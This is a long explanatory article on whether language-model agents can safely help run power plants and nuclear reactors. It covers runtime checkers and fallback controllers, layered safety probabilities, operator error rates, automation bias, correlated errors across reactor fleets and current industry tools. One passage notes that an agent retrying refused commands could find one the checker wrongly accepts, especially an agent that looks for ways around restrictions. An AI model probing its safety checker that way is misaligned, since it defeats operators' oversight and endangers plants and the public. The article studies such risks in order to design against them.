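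The other plant was a stirred chemical reactor, where the agent had to adjust the set points for temperature, level and inflow. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. In one fault, deposits reduced cooling, so the temperature kept rising with the cooling valve almost fully open. The agent cut the inflow, which lowered both the heat and the output, and the temperature came back under control.

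With a cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, after about two corrections on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four and used up its attempts in the other six without a valid proposal. Vyas and colleagues count a run as a failure whenever the fallback has to take over, even if the plant keeps running, so these six failures don't measure how often the model was dangerous.

The results are stronger evidence for the design than for the models. Checks and feedback turned several bad first proposals into good ones and stopped a weaker model from acting on its bad proposals. But ten runs per fault are too few to reveal rare failures, and the researchers told the agents what the fault was. In the tank plant, the database also listed which valves and pumps belong to each operating state, so a conventional program could have looked up much of the answer.

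In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues accept that a language model is the wrong tool when rules already cover the problem. A language model should help most with faults that nobody wrote a rule for. But the simulation can check the agent's proposals only for faults that someone has modelled, so the checks are weakest for the faults where the agent would be most useful.

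### The same command, safe and unsafe

A checker also needs data on the machine's current state. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman at Singapore Management University demonstrated this in November 2026 with the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a sensor that detects when someone reaches through a beam. The command is safe when the curtain is clear but not when something interrupts it. The wording is the same either way, so a checker given only the command must guess or get one case wrong.

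In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman tested four language models on 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. A model scored a point only if it allowed the command in the safe state and refused it in the unsafe one. The researchers first gave the models the command alone, then added the safety rules, and finally the state of the machine.

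| Checker | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Ordinary program that applies the rules | – | – | 15 |

The three points without state data came from random variation, since the model received identical text for both halves of the pair. Plain accuracy would have hidden the problem, because one model that refused everything was right in 66 percent of the 50 test cases, most of which were unsafe.

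The program was bound to get a perfect score, because the researchers used its rules to define the right answers. They also wrote most of those rules themselves, and took only the filling station's from a real controller. The models tested have 7 to 24 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading ones, which might well score 15. But even a better model can't supply a missing sensor reading, and where clear rules exist, a program of a few lines applies them faster and engineers can inspect it.

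The study is thus a warning against using a language model to screen another model's commands by their wording. Llama-Guard 3, a model that flags harmful text, flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) add that a model's confidence in its own answer can't replace a check, because the confidence shares the model's blind spots. Their company, MSBAI, is developing a system in which learned models propose actions, and fixed rules and validated physics software determine which are carried out, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its version for controlling small reactors is still a plan.

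### What a checker can miss

A checker enforces only written limits. The tank's checker prevents an overflow by closing the inlet valve, but if the tank supplies cooling water, keeping the valve closed too long leaves the equipment downstream without it. Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and the experience of staff, and even "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies how far, at what speed and in which conditions. A language model that turns such texts into rules can omit an exception.

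A correctly derived rule can still fail if the plant doesn't match the model behind it. If the tank's valve has worn and takes three minutes to close instead of one, the water rises 15 centimetres after the fallback acts. If the sensor reads 4.85 metres when the fallback acts, and that reading is 5 centimetres too low, the water reaches 5.05 metres and overflows. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for a range of closing times, but a wider range makes the checker refuse more commands that would have been safe, and a checker that refused every command would satisfy its safety rule but make the agent useless.

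A series of commands can cause harm even when each one is acceptable. An agent might raise and lower a boiler's temperature dozens of times a day, always within the permitted rate, until the metal cracks from fatigue. Or it might take two redundant cooling pumps out of service through separate maintenance plans. To prevent this, the checker has to keep a record of temperature cycles and of pumps out of service. Its designers therefore have to foresee which parts of the plant's history matter.

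Doing nothing can be just as harmful. If the agent sends no command while the temperature rises, a checker that only reviews commands has nothing to reject. Simplex handles this better because its decision module monitors the plant as well as the commands. Auto GCAS likewise monitored the F-16 itself when the pilot was unconscious.

Letting an agent retry refused commands creates another weakness. If the checker gives a reason for each refusal, the agent can find a valid command sooner, but it can also find one that the checker wrongly accepts. Bad commands that would rarely get past the checker by chance may then do so much more often, especially if the agent already looks for ways around restrictions. The system should allow only a few attempts and alert someone after a series of refusals.

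Time also limits what a checker can do. The runs by Vyas and colleagues took 31 to 54 seconds on average, depending on the fault and the model. The water in the example tank rises 5 to 9 centimetres in that time, so the fallback must be able to act without waiting for the agent. Checking a command against a list of rules takes almost no time but does not show how the plant will respond. A simulation does, but it takes longer. Conditions can also change after the check, for instance if someone reaches through the light curtain just after the checker approves a higher speed, so the machine's own interlocks must stay in place.

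Finally, the fallback needs a safe state to bring the system to. A gas-fired plant can shut down, and so can a reactor if something keeps cooling the core. A power grid has no such state, because disconnecting everyone is the accident operators are trying to prevent. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the fallback's commands during operation, so the fallback doesn't have to be verified in advance. In simulations, this prevented collisions between F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. This design would let a company use a more sophisticated fallback, but the checks would need an even more trustworthy model of the plant.

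### What must be shown when parts are combined

A company that has verified a checker still has to show that the whole system is safe. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent needs at least three separate checks, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In a plant, these checks would work roughly as follows.

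- **Before the system reads any instruments**, it can check whether an authorised person gave the instruction and whether the agent's plan follows the rules.
- **Once it has the readings**, it can check whether the plant is in a condition for which engineers approved the agent.
- **During the action**, it can check whether temperatures, pressures and flows stay within their limits.

Each check relies on an assumption that the one before it must guarantee. The last may be valid only in normal operation, for example, so the second has to make sure that the plant is in normal operation. If U, O and F stand for the success of the three checks in this order, the probability that all of them succeed is

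P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O).

Bensalem and colleagues multiply illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 for a robot in a care home to get 0.857. If the designers know only how often each check succeeds on its own, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, they can guarantee no more than 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. Improving the other checks cannot make up for a weak one. In the care-home example, if poor sensors reduce the 0.94 to 0.783, the result falls to 0.714, and raising the other two values to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.77.

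Each of these checks covers a different danger, so their failure rates roughly add up. To keep the total below one failure in 10,000, three equally good checks could each fail only about once in 30,000 times. A company that multiplies the rates instead will greatly overestimate its safety. Multiplying small rates into a tiny one is right for the agent, checker and protection system, because each layer there catches failures of the layer before it.

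The numbers are also hard to obtain. The steps of an agent's work depend on one another, so standard statistical methods that assume independent tests do not apply, and Bensalem and colleagues describe no complete method that does. Checks that use the same language model can fail together. A change of model also invalidates these measurements, though not the proof that a checker enforces a limit.

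Bensalem and colleagues show that a check made before reading the instruments cannot establish that the plant is in the right condition. They present the three layers as logically necessary, but these need not be three separate products, since one well-designed program could run all three checks at the right times. They limit the design to agents that have more time to plan than the checks take, so it suits choosing set points better than direct control.

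### Why mathematics is easier to check than a plant

This division of work can succeed very well in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A language model can write the proof, and the kernel, a small and heavily examined part of the software, accepts or rejects it. The model can therefore be useful even if it fails many times before it produces a proof that passes. *Automation and Validation* points out that a wrong proof by an AI would have to exploit an unknown error in the proof assistant to be accepted.

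The remaining risk is that someone proves the wrong statement. *Automation and Validation* describes aircraft collision-avoidance software that developers had formally verified, but only for objects flying at exactly constant speed and the same altitude. The proof was correct, but it did not cover the situations in which aircraft need such software.

Nobody can write down everything that "this command is safe" means for a power plant, whereas a mathematician can write down the whole statement to be proved, and the proof does not depend on a sensor. Engineers can state parts of the plant's safety requirements exactly, such as "the inlet valve never stays open when the reading is above 4.85 metres", and prove that the checker's code enforces them. They cannot prove in the same way that the list of limits is complete, or that the valve will close on command. Failed attempts are also more serious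 in a plant, because water keeps flowing into the tank, while a mathematician can wait a month for the next proof.

### Which roles suit a checker?

Supervisory control comes closest to meeting the conditions under which checks work. The agent chooses a few numbers, engineers can set limits on each, and there is time, usually minutes, to check them. If a check fails, conventional controllers can hold the last safe values or move to a lower output. If the plant also has an independent protection system, the model does not have to be nearly as reliable as the whole plant.

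Direct control leaves less time for checks, and conventional controllers already do most of it well. In a protection system, adding a checker to the agent gains almost nothing, because a program that could reliably check whether the agent is right to shut the reactor down or leave it running could make that decision itself.

Advice and maintenance plans are harder to check than set points because they are less exact. Software can reject a plan that takes both cooling pumps out of service, but it can't easily verify a diagnosis when several faults would produce the same readings. Companies rely mostly on people to catch errors in such advice and plans.

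## Is the right comparison a human operator?

The people who would check an agent's advice also make mistakes, and power companies run plants with them anyway. If an agent takes over an operator's job, it seems fair to hold it to the operator's record instead of the much stricter limits for a protection system. On this argument, an agent that errs less often than the person it replaces would make the plant safer, so rejecting it for being imperfect would leave the plant more dangerous.

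### How often operators make mistakes

Engineers estimate this using human reliability analysis. The Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* describes the best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). According to Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, THERP's data came from control rooms, bomb-building and chemical plants, supplemented by expert judgement.

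An analyst splits a task into steps, looks up the probability of each likely mistake, raises it for stress or inexperience, and allows for the chance that someone notices and corrects the mistake. A worked example that the NRC published in 1983 concerns a small leak of reactor coolant. In one step, the operator must keep the coolant's pressure and temperature within a permitted range. The operator may forget the step (a probability of 0.01), misread the pressure on a chart recorder (0.006), misread the temperature on a digital display (0.001) or misread the graph of permitted values (0.01). The probability of at least one mistake is

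1 − (0.99 × 0.994 × 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.027,

or about one in 37, before any allowance for stress or for a second look.

A simpler successor, SPAR-H, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies the relevant probability by factors for eight influences, such as available time, stress and training. In an example by Kelly and Boring, operators must restore a failed cooling-water system with just enough time (a factor of 10), under high stress (2) and in a very complex situation (5). Their chance of failure is 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1.

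| Task | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Reading a digital display | 0.001 |
| Reading a chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Remembering a step in a long procedure without boxes to tick | 0.01 |
| Diagnosing a fault with enough time | 0.01 |
| Diagnosing a fault with barely enough time | 0.1 |
| Restoring the cooling-water system in the example | 0.1 |

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, gives a typical range of one in 10 to one in 10,000 for the probability of an operator error after an incident has begun. It recommends that analysts assume a probability of at least one in 100,000 for any single error. Some analysts use a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which separately estimates the chance of a mistake and the chance of running out of time. If these are 1 and 5 percent, the operator fails in about 6 percent of cases.

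All these numbers are rough. The NRC acknowledged in 1983 that they rested largely on data from other kinds of work and on models nobody had strictly validated. Researchers have since gathered more direct evidence. For example, *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) uses simulator records to study how long crews take to diagnose a fault and what errors they make.

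Most of these figures are far above the limits for protection equipment, even allowing for a large uncertainty. SIL 3 allows at most one failure in 1,000 demands. An operator with enough time to diagnose a fault fails about once in 100, which is ten times the SIL 3 limit and a hundred times the SIL 4 limit. With barely enough time, the operator would not even meet SIL 1. Kelly and Boring reserve error rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 for exceptionally good performance, and warn that pushing the estimates lower to satisfy a regulator is unrealistic.

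### Why plants can tolerate these errors

Nuclear plant designers avoid relying on people to make quick decisions. In Germany and Britain, they generally assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems must be enough for that period. The AP1000, an American reactor design, can cool its core for 72 hours without any action by an operator. Alarms and checks by a second person give people more chances to correct their mistakes.

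Suppose a fault needs a diagnosis once every ten years, the operator gets it wrong once in 100 times, and the protection system then fails once in 1,000 times. An accident would happen about once in a million years. An agent with the operator's error rate would give the same result, provided that the protection system's failures are independent of the agent's errors.

The company could also test whether the agent meets the human standard. By the 3/p rule, this takes only 300 simulated emergencies without a failure, or 50 hours on one simulator at ten minutes each. Being able to test the agent this quickly is the best practical reason for using the human standard, although the simulated emergencies must still resemble real ones.

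### Errors that persist

An average error rate doesn't show whether someone will correct a mistake in time. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as intended, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

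Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut the flow from the pumps. In fact, steam forming in the reactor was pushing the level up. Water kept escaping through the open valve for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a second valve in the same pipe. About half of the core melted.

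The automatic equipment had responded correctly, and the operators undid part of its work. In the calculation above, their mistake would have disabled the next layer of protection, so multiplying the two failure rates would have been invalid. An agent with authority over the same pumps could make the same mistake. Because of the accident, the NRC's 1983 sample emergency procedure includes a warning that forbids operators to override the emergency pumps unless the coolant is safely below its boiling point. A simple checker could enforce that rule on an agent.

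The NRC uses Three Mile Island to warn analysts not to assume that operators with many hours available will eventually get it right. Once operators have a wrong picture of the situation, one error leads to others. The agency's handbook lists things that can stop this, including a new crew, a different location and new information, and a new arrival did help at Three Mile Island.

For an agent, a new arrival would have to be something other than a copy of the same model. If an agent writes a wrong diagnosis into its memory, its later steps build on it. Engineers can start a second copy without that memory, but it has the same training and may reach the same wrong diagnosis.

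THERP includes a formula for how much a second person helps. If two people each err with probability p, and the analyst judges their dependence to be moderate, the second errs with probability (1 + 6p)/7 when the first has erred. With p = 0.01, that probability is about 15 percent, so both err about once in 660 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent. With complete dependence, the second person always repeats the first one's error. Kelly and Boring assume moderate dependence between a supervisor who reads out a procedure and the operator who carries it out.

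### What operators do besides following procedures

On 11 March 2011, the tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also hit Fukushima Daini, a plant about 12 kilometres to the south. It knocked out most of the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors, leaving three of the four without their normal cooling after shutdown. The plant still had some outside power, but not where the pumps needed it. The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, and his staff planned a route for temporary cables and obtained the cables and replacement motors. About 200 workers then laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day. Meanwhile, operators kept the cores covered with water from a system meant for other purposes. All four reactors were safely in cold shutdown by 15 March.

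No procedure covered this situation. A language model might have suggested a cable route, and it could have searched equipment lists faster than a person. But nobody has shown that agents can reliably lead such a response, and even a good plan would have been useless without people to carry it out. Error probabilities measure how often operators fail, but usually leave out rescues that analysts didn't foresee. If a company deployed an agent that matched the operators' error rate and then cut staff, it could lose the ability to improvise a rescue without any change in the measured rate.

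Operators are also answerable for their decisions. They can lose their licences, and investigators can ask them what they saw and why they acted. An agent holds no licence, and its explanation of an action may not describe what produced it. The company could still be held answerable because it would remain responsible, but it would have to name someone with enough knowledge and authority to overrule the agent.

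The threat of punishment probably contributes less to safety than this suggests. Kelly and Boring summarise reports by 40 NRC inspection teams that investigated incidents. Problems with management and organisation appeared in 83 percent of the reports, problems with procedures in 65 percent and problems with individuals in 38 percent. An agent that follows a bad procedure in a badly run plant would face most of these problems. Its safety record, like a human operator's, would therefore depend partly on the plant.

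### One error in a hundred plants

Copies of a model can also change the risk across a fleet of reactors. Suppose a power grid disturbance causes the same unusual fault at 100 reactors at once. In one case, each reactor has its own crew, and each crew has an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging the fault. In the other case, copies of one agent run all the reactors, and every copy misjudges the same 1 percent of such faults.

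| | Independent crews | Copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one wrong decision | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than one in ten million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

The agent has the same error rate as the crews and usually makes no mistake, but when it does make one, it makes it at every plant. Even a cautious mistake, such as an unnecessary shutdown, could then do serious harm. American reactors supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, and losing them all at once could cause a blackout. During a blackout, the reactors would need emergency generators or other means to keep cooling their cores. A regulator that looked only at each plant's average error rate would miss this danger.

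Real crews are not fully independent either. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor had the same designer as Three Mile Island's. The operators cut the emergency flow because of the misleading water level, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The reactor was at low power, and they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. Crews with similar training and instruments can make the same mistake, though one crew may notice it sooner than another.

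Shared errors are also easier to correct if they appear in one plant at a time. After the first failure, engineers could withdraw or restrict the agent in every plant on the same day. The lesson from Davis-Besse did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in the 18 months before the accident there.

Companies could reduce the danger by using different models in different plants and by introducing updates at a few plants first. But models from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found in 2025 that on one benchmark, when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

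### When the agent advises and a person decides

Keeping a person in charge combines the agent's knowledge with the operator's judgement only if the operator can tell good advice from bad. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who watched instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a usually reliable computer aid responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it failed to report. Without an aid, students responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

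The last figure shows how accurate an agent would have to be. Suppose that an operator working alone misdiagnoses one fault in 100, and that an operator advised by an agent accepts all of its correct advice and 65 percent of its wrong advice. If the agent is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the advised operator errs in 3.25 percent, more than three times as often as the operator working alone. The agent reduces errors only if it is wrong less than about once in 65 cases. Licensed operators may be more sceptical than students, but studies with airline pilots have found similar errors.

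Long use of an aid can weaken the skills that operators need to overrule it. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. These mental tasks resemble a reactor operator's work more than hand-flying does.

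Budzyń and colleagues reported a similar effect in medicine in 2025. They looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these before they began using AI regularly and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may explain part of the decline. Nuclear operators already practise regularly in simulators, and a company could have them practise without the agent.

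### Adjusting advice to the operator's state

An agent might do less harm if it took account of how overloaded the operator was. NuHF-Claw, a control-room assistant that Xiao and colleagues proposed in April 2026, is designed to do this. It requires a person's approval when it estimates a high risk of human error, and may help the operator navigate the screens when the estimated risk is low. It uses ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, to simulate how long a person would take to search the screens, remember values and click the right buttons, but it does not measure the operator's state directly.

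The approval rule prevents the agent from acting alone in a difficult situation, but it also relies on the operator's judgement when the system estimates that the operator is most likely to err. Calling a second operator or leaving the response to automatic protection might be safer. The language model's assessment is also slow, taking up to 150 seconds.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a full-scale simulator with graduate students in nuclear science, not licensed operators. The paper gives the number of participants as three in one place and six in another. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on reactor shutdown procedures, with a reward for working fast. The system's estimates of time and workload agreed with the recordings and with questionnaires the participants filled in afterwards. The participants also marked each step on a card, which eliminated skipped steps, so the test shows little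 about one of the most common kinds of human error.

The paper reports no case in which the system's limits on advice changed what a participant did. It therefore supports the estimates of workload, but not the claim that adjusting the advice makes decisions safer. Xiao and colleagues plan longer trials with working control-room crews. To test the safety claim, they would have to compare crews with and without the system, and include some wrong advice to see whether the crews reject it.

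## What are language models doing in power plants now?

NuHF-Claw has so far helped only graduate students at a simulator. American nuclear plants already use language models for office and maintenance work, mostly to search documents and help staff with paperwork. Recent demonstrations and plans for automatic reactor control involve other kinds of software, which are also called "AI".

| System | Role | Kind of software | Status in late 2026 |
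|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA and Nuclearn's products | Office and maintenance work | Language models with document search | In use |
| AI tools for GSE's simulators | Operator training | Tools that write scenarios, quizzes and summaries | Announced |
| Nuclearn's decision support | Advice to operators | AI that draws on simulator data | Announced |
| Purdue's remote controller | Direct control | A model that learns by trial and error | Shown on a small research reactor |
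| ADANES | Every stage of a reactor's life, including control | Five layers, including simulations and cooperating agents | Announced |

None of these systems has taken over a protection system.

### Searching the records

Atomic Canyon developed its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Plants that belong to these organizations can use it. According to Axios, NIVA combines public NRC documents with the industry's own records, such as corrective procedures for equipment. One part answers questions from guides and reports, and another, the Operating Experience Assistant, searches for records of similar past events and lets the user ask about them.

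The search relies on FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The company told World Nuclear News that FERMI matches records by meaning as well as by keyword. A search for a leaking pump seal could find a report that mentions only water on the floor under the pump.

This design suits facts that a model can't infer from a pattern and has to look up, such as a valve's tag number. The search can still return an outdated procedure, or the model can misread the right one. A user who opens the source may notice either mistake, but a missing record is harder to notice. If five plants have reported a relay failure and the assistant finds three of the reports, nothing on the screen shows that two are missing. Keyword searches miss records too, so plants would have to test both methods on questions with known answers to see which misses fewer.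 Neither Axios nor World Nuclear News gives an error rate from NIVA's six-month pilot.

The pilot followed an installation at Diablo Canyon in California, which Atomic Canyon announced in November 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* calls Diablo Canyon the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI (AI that produces text or images). The plant's owner wanted to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

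### How many reactors use them?

In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum wrote that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year "and most have taken it," in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The passage is about AI products in general, not just NIVA. The best figure for NIVA covers only one early adopter, Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors (22 percent of the national total) at 12 plants. World Nuclear News doesn't report how many of Constellation's staff use the assistant or how often.

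Nuclearn, a competing start-up, claims more than 65 US partners. These include many existing plants but also NuScale, which is developing small reactors, so the figure is not a count of reactors. Nuclearn's software searches a plant's records to find how staff solved a problem before, and helps them file government paperwork faster. Plants have a lot of this paperwork because they document everything from a crack in the pavement to a fault in the reactor. Jerrold Vincent, Nuclearn's co-founder and finance chief, attributes the rapid adoption to an ageing workforce and complicated regulations.

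IEEE Spectrum also wrote that both companies' language models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations." That describes how plants use the products today rather than a ban written for them, though the rules on licensed operators and protected networks would keep such an assistant away from a reactor's controls anyway.

The separation is also incomplete. Axios describes NIVA as a tool that helps plant staff make more informed decisions. If those decisions include repairs to safety equipment, the assistant belongs in level C of ISO/IEC's classification, the same level as an agent that chooses set points. A third NIVA assistant, for troubleshooting, will come closer to diagnosis. As of August, Atomic Canyon planned to start piloting it before the end of the year.

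### Simulators and advice

On 6 October 2026, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, a maker of plant simulators, announced that they would combine their products. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes two separate projects. GSE plans to give instructors tools that turn a plain-language description into a training scenario, summarise how trainees performed, write quizzes suited to each trainee and explain the physics of the plant during a session. Nuclearn plans to use simulator data to build its own tools, including decision support for operators. The companies also announced a joint steering committee but reported no test results.

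A mistake in a training tool can affect what an operator does years later, even though the tool doesn't control any equipment. At Three Mile Island, operators cut the emergency water flow partly because their training had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill up. A wrong explanation from a language model could teach trainees a similar habit at every plant that uses the tool. Instructors can catch some of these errors because the simulator records every pressure, temperature and switch position. Ordinary software can check a language model's summary, such as "the crew closed the valve within two minutes", against that record. Checking an explanation of why the pressure rose would be much harder for such software.

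Nuclearn also plans to run large numbers of simulated scenarios to study risks and plant designs. Engineers could use the same facility to run the many simulated emergencies needed to test an agent. But if Nuclearn developed and tested its decision-support tool on the same simulator, engineers could not tell from the results whether the tool had learned the simulator's errors along with the plant's behaviour.

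### The Purdue reactor test

In July 2026, researchers adjusted the power of PUR-1, Purdue University's nuclear reactor in Indiana, from Idaho without anyone on site moving a control rod. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes it as the first such real-time test with a control system spread over several distant sites. Computers in Idaho exchanged data with the reactor through a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia and calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod.

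The researchers began with a digital control loop, which works on the same principle as a water tank's controller, and then added a reinforcement learning model. Such a model learns, usually in a simulation, by trying an action, receiving a score (for example, a higher one the closer the power stays to its target) and adjusting itself to score better. The system evened out small fluctuations in power, and the reactor's own safety systems could still override it.

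Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) mentions a language model. The test is therefore not evidence against Sikka's claim, which is about language models, and a failure would not have supported it. The distance and the learning model were new, but many commercial reactors already had automatic rod control.

PUR-1 is also a very low-risk place to try such things. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to the power used by about ten microwave ovens. That is roughly 10 kilowatts, while the core of a large commercial reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat. Just after a shutdown, radioactive decay produces 6 or 7 percent of the earlier power. This is less than a kilowatt in PUR-1 but around 200,000 kilowatts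 in the large reactor, enough to melt the core if cooling fails.

The laboratory's announcement omits how long the learning model was in control and how far the power strayed from its target. By the 3/p rule, even eight hours without a fault would support only the claim that the model fails less than once every 2.7 hours. The headlines went further than Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's scientific computing and AI division. He argues that if engineers can model a reactor accurately enough, they can eventually let AI "safely assist" in operating it.

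A commercial plant could not simply copy the arrangement, because the one-way networks that usually protect American nuclear plants would block rod commands from a distant cloud service. Purdue's engineers are interested in remote control because it could let one control room watch over several small reactors, perhaps hundreds of miles away, and save on staff. The laboratory says the approach fits NRC requirements because the new system works alongside the safety controls. That addresses protection, but a company would still have to deal separately with the rules on networks and licensed operators.

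### The Chinese plan

ADANES, short for Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is the name of a type of reactor as well as of the AI that would run it. The chain reaction in an ordinary reactor sustains itself, but an accelerator-driven core needs extra neutrons, which a particle accelerator supplies by firing a beam at a target. If the beam stops, the chain reaction stops too, no matter how good the AI is, although the core still needs cooling.

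The AI part has five layers, according to a China Daily report that Zaremba quotes: shared data, "physics-native world models", control of the physical system, coordination of intelligent agents, and "continuous evolution". A world model is software that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. The agents in the fourth layer might use language models, but the quoted description doesn't specify.

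If "continuous evolution" means that the software keeps learning while the reactor runs, the plan conflicts with the usual way of showing that a system is safe, because each change can make earlier test results obsolete. The designers could avoid this by training each new version separately and testing it before they install it. Zaremba describes a plan and a platform on which engineers are to verify it, but reports no test results and no reactor under the system's control. The Purdue test is stronger evidence because it shows that a learning controller can hold a very small reactor steady, whereas ADANES shows only what the Chinese Academy of Sciences hopes to build. Experiments with language models as reactor controllers, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, have taken place in simulators.

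### The Department of Energy's plans

Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, presented ambitions for AI in all of these jobs at the IAEA symposium in December 2025. Bahran described the digital twins that would advise operators, and AI that would explore reactor designs, analyse how they could fail and speed up licensing. 404 Media quotes a wish for a "gold standard" AI safety agent to help with licensing.

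404 Media doesn't explain what the slide's figure of less than five percent human intervention measures. If it is a share of decisions, and a plant makes one set-point decision every five minutes, people could make up to 14 of the 288 decisions each day. If it is a share of working time, one operator might watch the plant for up to about 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which would be a very different job. A reactor at steady full power already needs few manual adjustments, so on some definitions the target would not be a big change. The slide also covers only normal operation, but operators matter most when something goes wrong.

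Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute read it as part of a "concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop." Khlaaf also thought the presentation showed that using generative AI for nuclear work was the department's strategy, not just a few companies' idea. Bahran did say "of course, with humans in the loop," but about the AI design tools, not the operation of plants. The Genesis Mission, the department's broad programme for using AI in science and engineering, includes a challenge on nuclear energy. Idaho National Laboratory describes that challenge as having human-in-the-loop workflows from design to operation.

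The two descriptions may be compatible. A person can be in the loop by approving every command, by watching and stepping in when necessary, or by being on call. In the last two cases, the share of human decisions could be far below five percent. But an operator who seldom acts gets less practice, and so may be unable to take over despite being "in the loop."

### How an error on paper can reach the reactor

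Some of the department's plans concern documents rather than controls, and companies are already building such tools. Westinghouse has a language model for licensing support, and Microsoft and Nvidia offer generative AI that drafts permit documents and checks them for gaps. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that these tools can endanger a plant without ever touching its equipment.

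Suppose a language model drafts part of a reactor's safety analysis and copies a pressure limit of 170 bar from a similar reactor, when the correct limit is 165. If reviewers miss the mistake, 170 goes into the specification of the protection system. Programmers write code that shuts the reactor down at 170 bar, and other engineers prove that the code does so. All four protection channels have the wrong limit, and so does the analog backup, because its designers worked from the same specification. Redundant and diverse equipment protects against equipment faults, but not against a mistake in a requirement that all the equipment shares.

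People make such mistakes too, so the important question is whether using a model leaves more of them in the final document. In a made-up example, engineers write a report with 5,000 figures and get one in 500 wrong. If reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, one remains on average. If a model gets only one in 1,000 wrong, an equally good review leaves 0.5. But if the reviewers trust the model's polished draft and catch only seven out of ten, 1.5 remain, more than in the engineers' report. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA, who found no studies of how such automation affects the people supervising it and no substantiated evidence that language models can write suitable safety arguments.

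Guerra and Khlaaf expect that a review careful enough to overcome this misplaced trust would take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools. But the programmers used tools from early 2025, and writing code is different from writing a safety analysis.

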